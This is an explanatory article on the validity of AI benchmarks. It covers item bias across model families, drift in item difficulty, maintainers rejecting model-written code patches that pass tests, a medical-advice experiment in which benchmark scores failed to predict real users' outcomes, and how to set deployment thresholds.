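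| Ability on the other items | Success in family A | Success in family B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

Psychologists call this differential item functioning. It might happen because family A's training data covered the topic better. If a 1,000-item test has 50 such items and the rest are neutral, a model from family A with an ability of 1 will score about 1.2 percentage points more than an equally able model from family B. The gap between models on a leaderboard is often smaller than that.

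Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such items affect real rankings. They studied five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They split the people and organisations that uploaded the models into two halves, used one half's models to find the items with the smallest family differences, and rescored the other half's models on those items. The reduced tests kept the original balance of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random tests of the same length and balance.

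The overall rankings hardly changed. Among models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, however, the order often reversed:

| Benchmark | Reversed on items with small family differences | Reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
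| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of these near-tied models was almost as likely to reverse as to stay the same. Differences between families do not fully explain the effect, because on the first four benchmarks, near-tied models within one family also reversed order more often than they did on random items. The effect was larger between families, but no family gained on every benchmark.

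Zheng and Yang could not find out what the items that showed family differences had in common. Two AI annotators, who did not know which items these were, labelled items for features such as spatial reasoning, but none of the features reliably explained the differences. Zheng and Yang also warn that their reduced tests are not necessarily better measures. An item may favour a family because that family is better at something the benchmark should cover, and removing the item would remove part of the construct.

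### Scales calibrated on people

Some researchers want to apply item difficulties from human tests to models, or to try out new tests on models instead of people. Both uses require items to work in much the same way for people and models. Song and Hong (2026) examined the second use in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* They calibrated 14 questions about digital skills on 6,245 Korean adults, who rated on a four-point scale whether they could do things such as send a file or scan for malware. They also had one language model, gpt-oss-120b, answer as 1,300 invented people with matching ages, education, regions and sexes.

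With the item parameters fixed at their human values, 12 of the 14 items had an infit below 0.70 for the model's answers, meaning those answers were much more predictable than people's. The other two items, both about malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other tasks, malware scanning was 1.8 units harder in the model's answers than in people's.

The invented people also rarely lacked a skill completely. They chose the lowest rating in less than 0.5% of answers, compared with 21% for real people on the computer questions and 14% on the mobile ones. When Song and Hong specified that an invented person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest rating for 17% of the computer questions, compared with 78% for real people who reported the same. Yet the model's answers were about as consistent with one another as people's were, so an ordinary reliability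 check would not have revealed the problem.

This is good evidence against using these simulated answers to revise a human questionnaire. It is only indirect evidence about models' abilities, because the answers were self-ratings and a single model simulated every respondent. Song and Hong also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which used real algebra problems with human Rasch difficulties and found that models' abilities covered a narrower range than people's. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models, which is another reason to check human difficulties before applying them to AI.

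### Old difficulties and newer models

A common scale is most useful if evaluators can calibrate the items once and then use them to measure future models. To test this, they would calibrate on models released before some date, keep the item parameters fixed, and predict the answers of later models, which is a harder test than most published ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 safety questions and could predict a model's performance using 1–3% of the questions. This shows that a few questions can stand in for many, but not that their difficulties stay the same for later models. *RIDE* (2025) reports that difficulties estimated from 35 models kept almost the same order when researchers added five models and estimated the difficulties again. Since the original 35 still supplied most of the data, the order could have stayed much the same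 even if the old difficulties were quite wrong for the five new models.

Zheng and Yang list a 2026 Stanford course project by Keao Xu on whether item parameters stay stable across generations of models, but according to their comparison it did not include validation on held-out data. They also cite a method by Habba and colleagues that keeps item parameters fixed as a collection of benchmarks grows, which will work only if the parameters are stable. Item parameters estimated from one group of models have predicted other models' scores well on some benchmarks, but there is little evidence that they do so for later generations.

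Even moderate drift in item difficulty can bias ability estimates. Suppose a test's items all had a difficulty of 1, and a third of them have become one unit easier for new models because developers now train on similar problems. A new model with an ability of 1 will score about 58% instead of 50%, and its estimated ability will be 0.3 units too high. On a 100-item test, this bias is larger than the standard error of 0.2, and adding more items of the same kind will not reduce the bias. Recalibrating with the new models can hide the change, because the software estimates new difficulties. Evaluators who recalibrate should keep the old parameters and check which items have moved before they compare new models with old ones.

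## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

Even when its items are well calibrated, a benchmark score describes only performance on the test. Criterion evidence connects the score to an outcome outside the test, such as whether a software project accepts a model's code or whether someone who consults a chatbot goes to hospital when they should. Universities can collect such evidence for an entrance exam by comparing students' exam marks with their later grades.

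Evidence on whether benchmark scores predict performance in use is hard to obtain for AI models. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, but an experienced programmer has to read a patch to decide whether to accept it. Users also affect the outcome through what they tell the model and what they do with its answer. By the time researchers have recorded enough outcomes, developers have usually released newer models.

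### Why comparing only strong models hides a relationship

Correlations also shrink when everyone tested is about equally good, which psychologists call range restriction. Suppose a varied group of models averages 50% on a benchmark and completes an average of 40% of real jobs, with a standard deviation of 20 points on each measure and a correlation of 0.80 between them. If one model scores ten points higher than another on the benchmark, its job completion rate will be about eight points higher on average.

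A company compares only the leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread of scores divided by the old one (here 5/20, or 0.25), the company should expect a correlation of

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.04}} \approx 0.32$$

Models that score ten points higher on the benchmark still complete, on average, eight percentage points more jobs. But the leading models' scores are so close that other factors account for more of the difference in their completion rates. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the company could easily conclude that benchmark scores don't predict job completion.

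Two versions of a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, show a similar pattern. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists eight models' scores on both. The rank correlation between the versions is 0.83 for all eight models, 0.66 without the two weakest, and −0.2 for the four that scored between 47% and 50% on the old version. The last figure is negative because one model, SWE-2, dropped from first to last among the four, so it is weak evidence by itself. It shows how much a single model can affect the correlation when the range of scores is narrow.

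### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is the easiest place to look for criterion evidence, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which changes to merge into the code. Three recent measures use maintainers' judgment as the standard, each in a different way.

| Measure | Who made it | How acceptance was judged |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | METR | METR's own staff reviewed each patch |
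| March 2026 study | METR | Four maintainers reviewed patches for their own projects |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Tests and AI graders applied criteria that maintainers had written |

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR examined 15 patches for correctness, testing, documentation, formatting and general quality, and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including four that had passed all the tests. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with 42 minutes for all 15, so passing the tests did indicate that a patch was closer to finished. These estimates are rough, and zero out of 15 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 20%.

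For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some broke other code or did not fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

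The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports acceptance as a percentage of this human baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted figure of 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. The baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. Because of this uncertainty alone, an adjusted figure of 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

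METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, although tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI has warned. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, however, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems. A bigger limitation is that each model had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study is good evidence that a 60% test score does not mean maintainers would accept 60% of a model's patches, but it does not show what the model could achieve with feedback.

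### FrontierCode

Cognition tried to build maintainers' standards into its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

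Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks confirm that the model's own tests fail on the original faulty code, or that the patch changes only permitted files. A language model grades qualities such as readability. To find weak criteria, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and checks that an unusual but valid one passes.

One task asked for a new function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The maintainer had made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would move. A test that only compared the program's output would have missed the problem, since the user would see the same text either way.

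Version 2.0, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's launch comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so their scores are not fully comparable.

Fable's 49.1% score is a lower bound on its acceptance rate, the share of its patches that pass every blocker. The actual rate is probably higher, because a patch that passes can still lose points for quality. For example, if 60% of patches passed and met 82% of the weighted criteria on average, the score would be about 49%.

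In FrontierCode, maintainers set acceptance criteria in advance, and software applies them to patches the maintainers have never seen. FrontierCode is therefore closer to real acceptance than SWE-bench Verified is, but it still needs its own criterion evidence. Maintainers could provide this by reviewing a random sample of passing and failing patches without knowing which had passed. Outsiders cannot easily run this check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page for the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

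### Medical advice with a person in between

The clearest case of benchmark scores failing to predict performance in use comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

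Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

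| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

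Information was lost in both directions between people and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Sometimes the model was at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

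Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark could have predicted these results. From MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they selected 236 about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions while people using them scored below 20% on the scenarios. Results from simulated patients were only weakly related to real people's choices of action and unrelated to the conditions those people named.

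The fall from 95% to less than 35% in the table is too large for sampling error to explain. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence. Each of the ten scenarios had only about two dozen of the 236 questions, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The comparison was also mainly between scenarios, and three models are too few to show whether models with better exam results generally help people more.

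The participants were not ill, and they used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. They also cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

### Checking medical benchmarks against clinical records

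Randomized experiments are too slow to repeat for every new model. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa and colleagues (2025) propose using real clinical data to test whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. For example, if a benchmark built from licensing exams measures clinical knowledge, models that answer its questions about a disease correctly should also do well on the records of patients with that disease. The researchers tested popular medical benchmarks against clinical data and found significant gaps in construct validity.

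*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from clinical text, criticizes exam-based tests for relying on multiple-choice questions and tidy, standardized language. An exam question normally contains all the facts needed to answer it, while a real clinical record may be incomplete and full of irrelevant details.

Hospitals already have records, so using them is cheaper than running new experiments. But records are an imperfect standard, because some of the doctors' decisions in them were wrong. They also would not have revealed the problem that Bean and colleagues found, because they contain what a professional chose to write down, not what a worried patient would type. Records are therefore a better check on a tool for doctors than on a chatbot for the public.

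### Where scores did predict outcomes

Benchmark scores also predicted some results correctly in the same studies. MedQA scores correctly indicated that the models had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition when given the full scenario. The prediction failed only when ordinary people had to supply the facts and interpret the answers.

METR's time horizons roughly predicted how often a model's code would pass tests on real software, but not whether the code was ready to merge. On METR's own tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% chance of completing work that takes a person about an hour. On the 18 tasks from the 2025 study, which took people 1.3 hours on average, it passed the tests 38% of the time. That is close to what the horizon implies, but with a margin of error of 19 points, the result is also consistent with many other predictions.

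Benchmark scores may predict how models rank in use better than they predict how well each model performs. In METR's study with maintainers, the oldest Claude model produced test-passing patches for 30 of the 95 problems and the newest did so for 63, and maintainers' acceptance also rose. The tests were less useful for comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Epoch AI's two trials of models on its own staff's work are also consistent with benchmarks predicting rank better than performance. The leaders in the first trial were among the top five on Epoch's capability index, but no model in the second met the standard for employees.

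### Why separate results may not combine

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two claims can each be well supported while the claim that joins them is not. Evaluators who lack evidence about a whole job often make such a joining claim from studies of its parts. For example, they might conclude that a model's finished legal work will be good because a benchmark shows that the model reasons well about law and another study shows that lawyers catch its mistakes. Reynolds builds on Kane's chain of inferences, but focuses on whether the inferences were ever connected to each other.

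In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's memos. Suppose the tool also fails to find an important case on 20% of requests. The benchmark does not test for this because it supplies the texts, and the lawyers do not notice because nothing in the memo looks wrong. Both results are true, but a fifth of the finished memos have a serious defect, and multiplying 90% by 99% would not give a meaningful figure.

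Reynolds notes that companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading products, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

It may not be possible to combine two studies' results even when both use the same systems, requests and definition of a defect. Suppose that system A has a high benchmark score and system B a low one, and that each writes 100 memos. Reviewers catch 90% of all the defects. The numbers below are invented, but the mechanism comes from Reynolds. System A's errors are mostly omissions, which are hard to spot, while system B invents citations that any reviewer would catch.

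| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects left if reviewers catch 90% for each system | 1 | 4 |
| Defects reviewers actually catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects actually left | 4 | 1 |

The reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects (90%), and the benchmark predicts which system writes better drafts. But someone who chose a system based on these two facts would pick the one that leaves four times as many errors in the finished memos.

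Reynolds recommends looking for such gaps by writing down five things for each study: the system tested, the kinds of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of one study does not match the start of the next, someone has to supply evidence for the step between them. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, for example, the system changed from a model alone to a model used by a person. Comparing the five things would reveal the gap in the legal example with the missing cases, but not the one in the table, where all five match. Finding that gap requires knowing that reviewers catch some kinds of error more easily than others.

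Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach can already include these assumptions. The advice is still useful for AI because usually no single party sees the whole process. A developer tests the model, another company builds a product from it, and a customer decides how people will check the output.

### Deployment decisions based on a threshold

A company or regulator that approves any model above a certain score needs to know what outcome to expect at that score and how much outcomes vary among models that reach it. A correlation between scores and outcomes is not enough to determine either.

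In the invented example with a correlation of 0.80, which would be excellent criterion evidence, models that score 75% complete 60% of real jobs on average. If a company needs a model that completes at least 60% of jobs and sets its threshold at a score of 75%, about half of the models that score exactly 75% will not meet that requirement. Outcomes at each score have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the company could be 95% sure that a model would meet the requirement only if the model scored almost 100%. The benchmark would be useful for choosing which models to test further, but not for approving one.

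Pass marks set for people are especially doubtful as thresholds for models. The pass mark for MedQA is about 60%, and the models in Bean and colleagues' study mostly reached it. A model that passes has met only the exam requirement, whereas a medical student must meet several others. Supervised practice also teaches new doctors to draw out facts that patients forget to mention.

A score also depends on the setup used in the test. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 got its best score on FrontierCode 2.0 at an effort setting below its maximum, and that the maximum setting cost $44.70 per task. A company deciding whether a model is useful should test it with the settings and budget that its staff will have. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should test it with the strongest setup available, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out everything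 the model can do.

Reynolds proposes measuring the outcome directly instead of relying on the long inference from the benchmark. A law firm can take a random sample of its own requests, run them through the exact system it plans to use, including the lawyers' review, and count the errors in the finished memos. If it checks 150 memos and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 2%. This result covers only that firm's kinds of request and that version of the system, and it does not validate the benchmark. The firm would need a new sample if it changed the model, database or review procedure.
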